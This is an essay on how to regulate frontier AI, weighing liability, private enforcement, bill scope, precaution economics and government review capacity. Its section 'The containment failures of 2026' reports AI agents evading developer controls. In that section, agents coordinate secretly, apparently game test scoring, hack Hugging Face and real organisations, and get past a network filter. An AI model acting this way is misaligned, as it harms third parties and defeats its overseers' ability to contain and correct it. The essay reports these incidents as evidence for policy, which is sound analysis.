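Suppose the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected cost is $100 million. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of a smaller accident first, the award for that accident should be $2 billion, which a large developer could pay. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $100 million to remove the risk before release, without any regulator telling it how.

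If the chance of a smaller accident is only 1 in 10,000, the award rises to $1 trillion, and the original problem returns. Weil's proposal therefore depends on disasters having smaller precursors. That is plausible for an AI agent that causes damage while pursuing a task, because it will probably make minor mistakes before major ones. It is less plausible for a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, because the first successful misuse might be the catastrophe.

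The court would also need values for *q* and *H*, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. It could at least study a real accident, whereas a licensing agency would have only test results. But two juries could reach figures a thousand times apart. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the victims' own losses came to $5 million, a $2 billion award would be 400 times as large.

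Plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a developer's model caused their harm. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Even if it does, the developer can argue that the criminals were responsible, or that they could have done the same with a competitor's model. SB 1047 would have addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, traceable to that model, though tracing is much harder once people have downloaded and altered a model's weights. The bill would also have voided contracts in which customers gave up their right to hold the developer liable under it, and told courts to look past corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid paying. Such provisions would make liability more credible without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

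Liability may make developers too cautious. Much of a useful model's benefit goes to people who never pay its developer, so a company that pays for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, and Congress responded in 1986 by moving most claims to a compensation fund. Operation Warp Speed, the abundance movement's favourite success, also depended on a federal law that shielded the makers of Covid vaccines from almost all claims for damages. The government reviewed those vaccines beforehand and then limited what injured people could claim, so approval substituted for liability, the reverse of what Weil's readers might want.

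AI liability is most promising where accidents are fairly common, victims can identify the company responsible, and the company can afford to pay. These conditions fit the injuries covered by SB 243 and many of those covered by the AI LEAD Act, but they fit a biological attack poorly, and that is the harm for which supporters of approval most want a check before release.

### When officials will not sue

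Leaving enforcement to an Attorney General prevents obstructive lawsuits, but it also lets one official make a law ineffective by ignoring it. The office may lack staff, or its head may not want to antagonise an important industry. Sean Farhang argues in *The Litigation State* (2010) that Congress has often created private rights to sue because it did not trust the president to enforce its laws. Legislators have similar reason for distrust with AI, since technology executives could reach President Trump directly about the May 2026 order and the people an unsafe model might injure could not.

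Environmental law offers a compromise. Under the Clean Air Act, private citizens can sue a polluter for breaking emission limits, but they must generally give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the violation in court. An AI law could use the same procedure, let private plaintiffs seek only penalties, and reserve injunctions for the Attorney General. A developer would then face enforcement even if officials did nothing, but an advocacy group could not delay a release. The law would still need to cap total penalties to avoid the Illinois problem, and to bar suits financed by competitors.

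Private plaintiffs would also need evidence, most of which is inside the company. SB 53 offers them little help because it protects employees only when they report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It would not protect an employee who gave the same information to a private plaintiff's lawyer.

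## How many purposes one AI bill should carry

People with other priorities can hold up a project by suing, and legislators can cause similar delays by writing those priorities into the law that funds or permits it. Klein named the problem after the everything bagel, which he thinks is the best kind because the baker adds just enough toppings. A frontier AI bill meant to prevent a catastrophe could have the same problem if its sponsors add other aims, such as fair hiring or cheaper computing.

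### How an added goal becomes an obstacle

*The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (Klein, 2023) describes Tahanan, a San Francisco building of 145 studio flats for chronically homeless people. It took three years to build and cost less than $400,000 a flat, while affordable housing in the city typically took at least six years and cost $600,000 to $700,000 a flat. Tahanan's developers had a $50 million private grant, so they avoided the conditions that come with public money.

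| Goal | Condition on publicly funded housing | Effect, according to Tahanan's lead developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help small local firms | Contractors should have less than $7 million in annual revenue | Rules like this could add six to nine months and millions of dollars |
| Make homes accessible | The Mayor's Office of Disability reviews the building, which must already meet federal disability law | A late objection to door thresholds could delay residents by months and cost $2 million in financing |
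| Improve design | The Arts Commission holds its own review | Another body to satisfy |
| Support public power | The building must buy electricity from the city's utility | A supplier with a reputation for being hard to work with |

Few people would oppose any of these goals. But a goal has no effect until the city turns it into a condition, and whoever checks that the builder has met that condition can delay the project. The people who benefit from the condition also have a reason to fight its repeal. The rule on small contractors began in 1984 as a preference for firms owned by women and minorities. When California banned such preferences in 1996, the city kept the rule but rewrote it to favour small firms.

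The conditions don't explain all of the cost difference. A factory made most of Tahanan's flats, which saved time and money, and a 2017 state law let the developers skip the city's discretionary planning review. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote that law and later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

Klein feared that similar conditions would undermine the $39 billion federal programme to subsidise semiconductor factories. One condition required companies receiving more than $150 million to have a child care plan, according to EdSurge's *Microchip Companies Create Child Care Programs to Win Federal Funds* (2024). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told Klein that child care served the main goal. A new factory needed thousands of workers, and she thought companies could not find enough builders without recruiting more women.

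Events since then give each of them some support. By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The report lists late federal money, a shortage of skilled workers, customer demand and environmental review as reasons for factory delays. It does not list child care, and the labour shortage fits Raimondo's argument. But the first final award came more than two years after Congress passed the subsidies, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that judging applicants on fewer criteria could speed up the process.

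Klein did not expect child care alone to make the programme fail. He also accepts that adding goals is sometimes right, but says that governments add requirements far more often than they remove them.

### Counting the purposes of SB 1047

A reader can apply Klein's argument to an AI bill by listing the bill's purposes, counting the duties that serve each one, and asking whether the bill could still achieve its main purpose if legislators deleted everything else. If so, the additions need their own justification. Otherwise they belong to the main purpose, as Raimondo claimed about child care.

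| Provisions of SB 1047 | Purpose | Effect of deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol, risk assessment and ban on unreasonably risky releases | Preventing a catastrophe | The bill loses its main purpose |
| Compulsory audits | Preventing a catastrophe | The state relies more on developers' own accounts |
| Identity checks on large data-centre customers | Preventing a catastrophe | Someone could more easily train a dangerous model unnoticed |
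| Whistleblower protection | Preventing a catastrophe | Officials learn less from employees |
| CalCompute | Wider access to computing power | The safety duties are unaffected |

In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Dean Ball called SB 1047 "a sweeping bill" and said the public had barely discussed its data-centre rules. That is a fair criticism of the bill's size, but it had only two purposes, and most of its provisions were different ways to achieve one of them.

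CalCompute was a plan for publicly owned computers that academics and others could use to train AI models. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of SB 1047, attributes the idea to Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit. The group co-sponsored the bill with two AI safety organisations, and the sponsors apparently agreed to combine their wish lists.

SB 53 kept CalCompute, but an analysis by the California Legislature shows that even planning it depended on a separate funding decision. The state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), an independent group then organised the planning consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. The group, which also calls itself CalCompute, asked private donors for about $13,700 towards the report that the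 law requires by 1 January 2027.

SB 53's safety duties took effect in January 2026 regardless of CalCompute's progress. In San Francisco, every condition applied to the same building, so a problem with one could delay the whole project. CalCompute and the safety duties, by contrast, are separate programmes in one statute, and a developer must publish its safety framework even if CalCompute fails. Adding CalCompute therefore did little harm to the safety programme, but CalCompute's supporters have not gained much from it.

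That separation may not last. In November 2026, the Government Operations Agency recommended that independent researchers use CalCompute to test advanced AI systems. It proposed paying for the project with a surcharge on the fees developers pay outside verifiers. CalCompute would then serve the law's main purpose, but the surcharge would make each safety check more expensive. Daniel Romo, the consortium's director, supports independent testing but told StateScoop that it was "such a small aspect" of the public's needs. Safety testers might have to compete for computing time with universities and charities that have other uses for it.

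### Colorado's AI Act and the objection to anti-discrimination duties

A law with only one purpose can also be broad if it covers many activities. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and renting homes. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to run risk-management programmes and write impact assessments. Nearly all of these duties served the same purpose, so Klein's complaint about competing goals hardly applies.

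Ball objected to the law for other reasons in the Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024). The foundation is a technology think tank where he was a fellow. He mainly complained that the duty had no clear limit, since a business would have to consider every way in which its system might put any legally protected group at a disadvantage. Colorado's law and similar bills in two other states also referred businesses to a voluntary risk guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guide recommends consulting a wide range of groups, including trade associations, environmental groups, users and affected communities. Ball thought it so broad that a critic could always find something a business had failed to do.

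Ball also pointed out that some of the scholarship behind algorithmic impact assessments cites NEPA, and that the idea of such assessments predates general-purpose AI models. As with SB 53, the comparison with NEPA is weak because the AI act gave opponents no right to sue. His point about limits is stronger. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but it cannot check every effect on every group in every business that uses the model.

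In part of the essay, Ball rejects the goal itself, which he calls "a progressive cultural agenda". Readers who think biased software is a serious problem have no reason to accept that part. Discrimination in hiring and lending is already illegal whether or not a company uses AI, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software influenced the decision. Requiring businesses to tell applicants would make the existing law easier to enforce, and would be much less work for them than a full impact assessment. Neither requirement would show whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, so leaving both to another law would not weaken a frontier safety bill.

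Colorado's original act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged its constitutionality, and a federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement based on a bipartisan committee's recommendations.

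Colorado's new law drops the duty of care against discrimination, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. It requires documentation and gives consumers certain rights when software "materially influences" an important decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the law still applies broadly.

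### Broad coalitions and shared measures

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball warned that safety advocates might respond with a much broader bill. He quoted Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, who had asked whether they should join "a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill" that would combine SB 1047 with measures on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Ball saw early signs of such an alliance in the campaign for SB 1047, when one of the bill's sponsors recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Some of them dismissed the risk of catastrophe but still supported the bill.

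Ball conceded that the strategy "could even work", but feared it would turn a generally pro-technology movement against technology. He advised safety advocates to split SB 1047 into smaller bills. He later told 80,000 Hours that people who fear an AI catastrophe are "more at home on the political right" than on the left.

The damage from a broad bill would depend on how it pursued its added goals. Suppose an authority had to approve each frontier model and could refuse one because of its effects on weapons, actors' jobs or election rumours. Each concern would need its own evidence and officials, and any one could delay the release, much as San Francisco's conditions can delay a block of flats. If the same bill instead gave actors a separate right to control digital copies of their voices, a dispute over that right would not delay a safety review.

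Supporters of broad coalitions reply that a well-focused bill is useless if it cannot pass. Matthew Yglesias agrees with Klein about subsidies, but in Slow Boring's *Every policy objective, all the time, all at once* he accepts that legislators sometimes have to combine measures to win enough votes. SB 1047 passed the State Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, with support from SAG-AFTRA and Musk. In response to Ball, Astral Codex Ten wrote that the campaign had also won sympathetic coverage from socialist magazines, because the fight over SB 1047 had weakened the left's suspicion that safety advocates served the technology companies.

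But a coalition doesn't always need extra measures, because its members can want the same measure for different reasons. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) made this case a month before the veto. Arnold and Toner wanted people worried about catastrophe to work with critics of present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. Both groups need officials who understand AI, better ways to measure what models can do, and a public system for tracking accidents. Arnold and Toner also recommended disclosure, clear liability and independent audits. Federal agencies could require outside auditors to certify some of the AI systems they buy, and a public board could supervise those auditors, as one already does for the auditors of public companies.

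Such a measure can gain supporters without adding duties, which avoids much of the problem Klein describes. But two groups may use the same name for different things. A specialist who tests whether a model can help make a virus is unlikely to be the right person to audit a hiring tool for bias. If "AI audit" means both tests, a developer faces two duties and the bill again has two purposes. It is easier for both groups to support hiring capable officials, because a government needs them whichever risk it regulates.

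### Whether narrow bills have done better

Narrow AI bills often become law. Newsom said he had signed 17 other AI bills from the session that produced SB 1047, and in 2025 he signed SB 243, the law on companion chatbots. But most narrow bills also place lighter requirements on powerful companies, so their success may have little to do with how many purposes they have.

SB 1047 and SB 53 make a better comparison because they had the same author, went to the same governor and both included CalCompute. In SB 53, Wiener kept CalCompute but dropped SB 1047's ban on risky releases, and Newsom signed the bill. This suggests that the extra purpose was not what led to SB 1047's veto. New York's RAISE Act was about frontier safety and had no computing project, but Governor Hochul still insisted on weakening it. Colorado's law also had one main purpose, and the legislature replaced it before it took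 effect.

In these cases, the strictness of the duties mattered more than the number of purposes. Four measures in three states are too few to establish a rule, and none was as broad as the bill Wiblin described. The EU's AI Act is closer in breadth because it regulates both general-purpose models and high-risk uses such as hiring. In 2026, European lawmakers postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses without delaying the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began that August.

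## Whether irreversible harm justifies stopping first

Supporters of a narrow frontier AI bill usually want it to prevent a few extreme disasters. Some of them otherwise share the abundance movement's dislike of permits, and treat frontier AI as an exception. A city can repair a badly built bridge and a regulator can withdraw a harmful drug, but nobody may be able to recall an engineered virus or regain control of AI systems that have escaped their developers. The argument has four premises:

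1. A frontier model could cause harm that nobody can undo or compensate for afterwards.
2. Such harm is likely enough to matter for policy.
3. Stopping a model until someone has checked it makes the harm less likely.
4. The fall in risk is worth more than the benefits people lose by waiting.

The contrast with bridges and drugs is partly wrong, because their failures also cause irreversible harm. Bridge collapses kill people, and withdrawing thalidomide did not heal the children it had already injured. But a society survives mistakes of that size and can correct their causes, as Congress tried to do when it rewrote the drug law in 1962. Losing control of AI might take away that ability, and a severe pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone could respond. Most of the harms people fear from AI, including biased hiring, bad advice and most cyberattacks, leave time to change the rules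 afterwards, so irreversibility does not justify stopping a model because of them.

### The value of waiting

Irreversibility matters even to people who are not especially afraid of risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher explained why for decisions about developing wild land.

Suppose a government can dam a valley this year or next. A dam started now is worth $100 million, and one started next year is worth $95 million. The untouched valley will be worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal probability, and a study will show which by next year. On average the untouched valley is worth $90 million, which is $10 million less than a dam started now. But if the government waits for the study, it can build if the valley is worth $20 million and keep the valley if it is worth $160 million. Waiting is therefore worth $127.5 million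 on average, which is $27.5 million more than building now.

If the study were certain to reveal nothing, waiting would lose $5 million. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it should build now and change its mind later if necessary. The OECD accordingly lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three conditions for quasi-option value, the economists' term for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, that value is $32.5 million, the difference between waiting with the study and waiting without it.

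For AI, publishing a model's weights comes closest to flooding the valley, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer can usually switch off a model it hosts. The value of waiting therefore supports a check before weights are published more strongly than a check before a hosted release, unless the hosted model could cause irreversible harm before anyone switched it off.

A pause is also justified only if someone learns from it. If a rule holds back a model while officials do no tests, it delays the model's use without showing anyone more about its risks. Some things can be learned only from use, as the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was, so a small early release that the developer can reverse may reveal more than a long delay.

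The costs of waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that policy costs in general can be irreversible, and mentions fishing fleets, whose owners cannot easily convert their boats to another use. If a patient dies before an AI system helps to find a treatment, that loss is irreversible. A country that gives up a technical lead may also be unable to regain it. Gans (2024) observes that economists of innovation usually worry that new technology arrives too slowly, whereas calls to pause AI adoption reflect the opposite worry.

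### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against a danger before they have proof of it. The law professor Cass Sunstein is among its best-known critics, but he objects only to some versions and calls the weak ones sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). One weak version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says countries should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version is enough to justify a disclosure law such as SB 53.

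Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, regulators should restrict an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. Sunstein (2003) sums up this attitude as "better safe than sorry". Hassett's promise that AI models would have to be "proven safe" before release is an example of this approach.

Sunstein objects that precautions create their own risks. If a regulator bans a drug because it might be dangerous, patients face the risk of going untreated. Nobody has proved that the ban is safe either, so a consistent follower of the strong precautionary principle would have to reject both the drug and the ban. People overlook this because they notice only one of the dangers. With AI, a delay might keep a hospital from using a new model to find flaws in its software before attackers do, or give the lead to a less careful developer.

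In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes two narrow principles for treating some risks differently from others. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome is a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it.

Keeping the option to act later imposes some burden, but it need not require stopping anything. SB 1047's shutdown and security duties, for example, would have preserved that option while imposing a fairly modest burden. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, proposes the less burdensome approach of building up government's abilities first. Winter and Bullock criticize the precautionary principle for giving little guidance about what to regulate, since it starts from ignorance of the risk.

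That advice works if trouble develops slowly enough for government to use the abilities it has built. If the first serious failure were irreversible, it would be too late to use them. Winter and Bullock partly anticipate this problem by including mandatory testing before release among the powers that government should prepare.

### What the economic models assume

The economist Charles Jones has asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for growth. Jones (2025) imagines that AI raises growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but might kill everyone. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a version in which the risk is 1% a year. After 40 years, people would be about 50 times richer, but the chance that humanity had survived would be about 67% (0.99^40).

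Whether they should take this one-in-three gamble depends on how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich. Under logarithmic utility, a common formula, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and people in the model accept the gamble. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even unlimited wealth has a limited value. Jones finds that people with a coefficient of 2 or more are much more cautious. In his 2025 example, the highest risk they accept falls from 33% to about 2%.

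These figures are thresholds, and Jones does not claim that the actual risk is near either of them. The model also measures the benefits as income. If AI cured fatal diseases, the gain would include years of life, which do not lose value as quickly as extra income does, and cautious people would have reason to accept more danger. The model also compares developing AI with not developing it. Someone judging a two-month safety review needs to know how much the review would lower the risk, which Jones's thresholds do not measure.

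Most rules are closer to a gradual approach than to stopping first. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can each adopt a new technology that makes them more productive but might prove harmful. Because society learns about the danger over time, the best policy is usually to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. Unregulated companies choose badly when they do not bear all the damage they cause.

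Acemoglu and Lensman support caution, but not necessarily a licence for frontier models. They find that a rule treating every industry the same helps but generally falls short of the best policy. A government following their reasoning might let software companies use a model before power stations. Their reasoning is less useful for a danger that arises during training, before any industry has adopted the model. Like Arrow and Fisher's result, theirs also depends on society learning during the early period of slow adoption.

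None of these economists can say how likely a catastrophe is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a worked example with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control during a rapid advance in AI. That figure is a judgment about a scenario, not based on past cases, and other informed people would put it far lower. In Jones's model, even the boldest people would refuse to proceed if the chance were 75%, and even the cautious ones would go ahead if it were 0.1%. It is therefore easier to argue that catastrophe is likely enough to justify a precaution with few drawbacks than to justify a ban.

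### When delay pays

The rule for drugs compared approving a product with refusing it. A delay needs a slightly different calculation, because people get the benefits eventually. Let *d* be the amount by which the delay cuts the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, *L* the loss from the catastrophe, *b* the benefit forgone in each year of delay, and *t* the number of years. Delay pays when

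*d* × *L* > *b* × *t*.

The table gives the smallest reduction in the probability of harm that would justify each delay. The dollar amounts are invented, though $100 trillion is roughly the world's annual economic output.

| Case | Benefit lost per year | Length of delay | Loss from catastrophe | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review of one model | $60 billion | 2 months | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
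| Pause across the industry | $1 trillion | 1 year | $100 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| Much longer pause | $1 trillion | 10 years | $100 trillion | 10 percentage points |
| One-year pause to prevent extinction | $1 trillion | 1 year | $8,000 trillion | 0.0125 percentage points |
| Delay that does not reduce the risk | Any amount | Any length | Any amount | Delay never pays |

A short review of one model is fairly easy to justify, partly because customers can keep using the previous model during the review. The ten-year pause is harder to justify than it looks in the table, since the benefits of AI would probably grow over ten years.

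The extinction case values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. On those figures, a year's pause is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in 8,000, and a larger *L* would justify it on an even smaller reduction. But a delay can also raise the risk, for instance by letting a reckless competitor take the lead, and an increase of one chance in 8,000 would count equally against the pause. With stakes this high, the argument depends mostly on whether delay makes the world safer at all.

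In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) explains how a delay could fail to reduce risk. He distinguishes step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model, from state hazard, the danger of having a given model in use. State hazard builds up every month. Slowing development spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds to the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. If the models already in use carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, a year's pause would expose the world to an 11% risk. If nobody did safety research during that year, the next step would be just as dangerous as it was before the pause.

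Delay helps in Gan's model only if researchers use the time to make later models safer, and nobody has measured how productive such research is. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's 75% risk for development at full speed, which takes 18 months. The regulator can delay development by 12 months before a rival catches up, so it has 30 months in all. To keep the monthly risk below about 1%, as the regulator wants, safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, even if a developer devoted all its computing power to safety.

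If the research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. If it is somewhat more productive than that, a developer can do both by working only on safety at first and then resuming development. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

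Those percentages are only as reliable as the forecasters' guesses behind them. Gan also treats the rival as a fixed deadline, though a real rival might speed up or slow down in response. His reasoning about what a pause must contain does not depend on the particular numbers. A rule that halts training but lets the developer use all the freed computers to serve customers gives researchers no new protection to apply when training resumes. If the rule requires the developer to use that computing power for safety, *d* is more likely to be positive.

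### Nuclear power

Fear of catastrophe shaped policy on nuclear power for decades, and some of the precautions may have caused more deaths than the accidents that prompted them.

Germany had 17 working reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. It closed eight of them that year and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data to predict what each power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and imports replaced most of the rest. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year in total. They valued the reduction in accident risk and nuclear waste at $0.2 billion a year, or only $2 billion under an assumption ten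 times as pessimistic.

Their estimate of the cost is uncertain. A second method, based on pollution-monitor readings, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year, about half the main estimate of $8.7 billion. The published version, Jarvis (2022), *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still concluded that the costs exceeded the benefits unless policymakers greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

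The break-even rule shows how large that overestimate would have to be. Jarvis and colleagues cite a forecast that Fukushima will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion. At the highest figure, closures that cost $12 billion a year would have to prevent one such accident every 62 years to break even, or roughly one every two centuries if they cost €3 billion a year. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for some 14,000 reactor-years with two accidents of the highest grade, which implies about one every 700 years for ten reactors. Even so, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people notice a nuclear accident but can rarely trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

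Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident and burned more imported fuel instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions and that people used less heating. It attributes at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Those cities held 28% of the population, and the same death rate across the country would mean about 4,600 deaths. For comparison, the paper puts deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and cites a projection of 130 deaths from radiation.

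The 2019 version claimed that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The abstract of the 2021 version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi), keeps the finding about cold weather but omits that comparison. The comparison was awkward anyway, because the evacuation was itself a precaution.

As prices rose, Japan's government also urged people to save electricity, for example by setting air conditioners no lower than 28°C. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates that these campaigns may have led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, with a particularly large effect on very hot days. It attributes only 10–30% of the fall in electricity use to prices. Neidell and colleagues had found little effect on summer deaths, perhaps because they studied only prices. The estimates overlap, so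 they should not be added together. The 7,710 figure also depends on how the government handled the shortage, since officials could have exempted elderly people from the air conditioning advice.

WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) reports an international team's conclusion that radiation from the 1986 disaster could eventually kill up to 4,000 people. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) discusses research by Makarin, Qian and Wang suggesting that the disaster ended nuclear plant construction in the United States. An earlier account of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the worldwide slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Those delays kept older, less safe plants running. This closely resembles Fukuyama's complaint, and the same could happen with AI if a slow review kept customers on an old model with weaker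 safeguards.

Nuclear power is still an imperfect guide to frontier AI. By these estimates, its worst accidents killed thousands of people at most, whereas the feared AI disasters could kill millions or everyone. Engineers could estimate the risk of a nuclear accident from decades of operating experience, and researchers could measure how many people coal was killing. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. Germany also closed reactors that had worked for decades, which is more like withdrawing an established AI model than spending two months examining a new one.

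Even so, the German and Japanese evidence is a serious objection to counting only the danger of going ahead. With an AI rule, what people use instead matters as much as it did in Germany. If customers use last year's model from the same developer during the delay, they lose little and probably take on little extra risk. If they switch to a downloaded model without safeguards, the delay could make a disaster more likely.

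### The containment failures of 2026

Several AI systems acted outside their developers' control in 2026, and people regained control each time. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which evaluates frontier models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them.

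Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run.

These incidents strengthen the case that AI agents can defeat the limits their developers set. They are weaker evidence of irreversible harm, because the developers could still shut the agents down. They are also the kind of smaller accident that Weil's liability proposal depends on, so the proposal may be more workable than it seemed when such accidents were hypothetical.

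The recoveries offer little reassurance. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Anthropic's incidents went back to April. A more capable system trying to stay hidden could do a great deal in a week. One would also expect a run of recoverable failures before an unrecoverable one, so the record cannot show that an unrecoverable failure is unlikely.

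The incidents happened during testing and training, so a rule requiring approval only before public release would not have prevented them. A rule that only required more tests might have made them more frequent, since the tests gave the agents both the hacking tasks and the chance to attack real systems. To reduce this danger, a rule would have to cover training and internal use, and require developers to run hazardous tests on computers isolated from outside networks.

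In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the company could evidently bear a short halt. After the September incident, it paused again and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI would make that judgment itself, without needing the agreement of any outside body.

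## Whether government can carry out the review

An outside body could check OpenAI's judgment about its own safeguards only if its staff understood those safeguards and could examine the models. For AI review, the abundance movement's wish for a more capable government matters at least as much as its dislike of constraints, because a weak reviewer can delay safe models and still miss dangerous ones.

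### What state capacity consists of

Jennifer Pahlka founded Code for America, a non-profit that improves government technology, and helped set up the US Digital Service. In *The How We Need Now* (2024), she and Andrew Greenway argue that state capacity depends on hiring the right people and removing the wrong ones, cutting excess procedure, investing in digital systems, and letting the people who carry out a policy correct the people who write it.

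Pahlka's essay *Culture Eats Policy* (2023) shows how government hiring can fail. Jack Cable, a teenager who had won a contest to find security flaws in Air Force systems, applied to join the Pentagon's digital unit. Personnel staff did not understand the technical skills on his CV and rejected him, and he was advised to spend a year selling computers at Best Buy. An agency reviewing AI would need many people like Cable, and would have to compete for them with AI companies that pay far more.

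Most of Pahlka's cases concern services that government runs itself, such as unemployment benefits. A reviewer of frontier AI also depends on a private company's cooperation, so its list of needs is longer:

- **Technical staff**, who can design tests as well as run them.
- **Access**, including to a version of the model without its safeguards, since otherwise testers learn only how well the safeguards work that week.
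- **Computing power**, because an AI agent may succeed at a dangerous task only once in many attempts.
- **Security clearance**, because governments keep secret much of what makes a weapon work.
- **Authority** to do something about a bad result.
- **Speed**, if a developer is waiting.

More funding could not provide all of this at once, because some of the science is missing. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests would check only whether an AI agent had, for example, booked the right flight. The agent might have made a huge mistake along the way, and a tester would find it only by reading every step the agent took. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carries the Associated Press report, there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

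### The public institutes

The American body that evaluates frontier models is a small division of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration began referring to AI as "super intelligence", and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since.

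CAISSI has also stopped publishing its safety reports, and by August Congress was asking why. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by La Nación fear that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry, though others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more money.

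Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. It says it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and had tested over 30 advanced models by that December. Its simulated cyberattacks using Anthropic's Mythos are among the best public evidence about what a frontier model can do. But British law does not require developers to give the Institute a model or to act on its findings.

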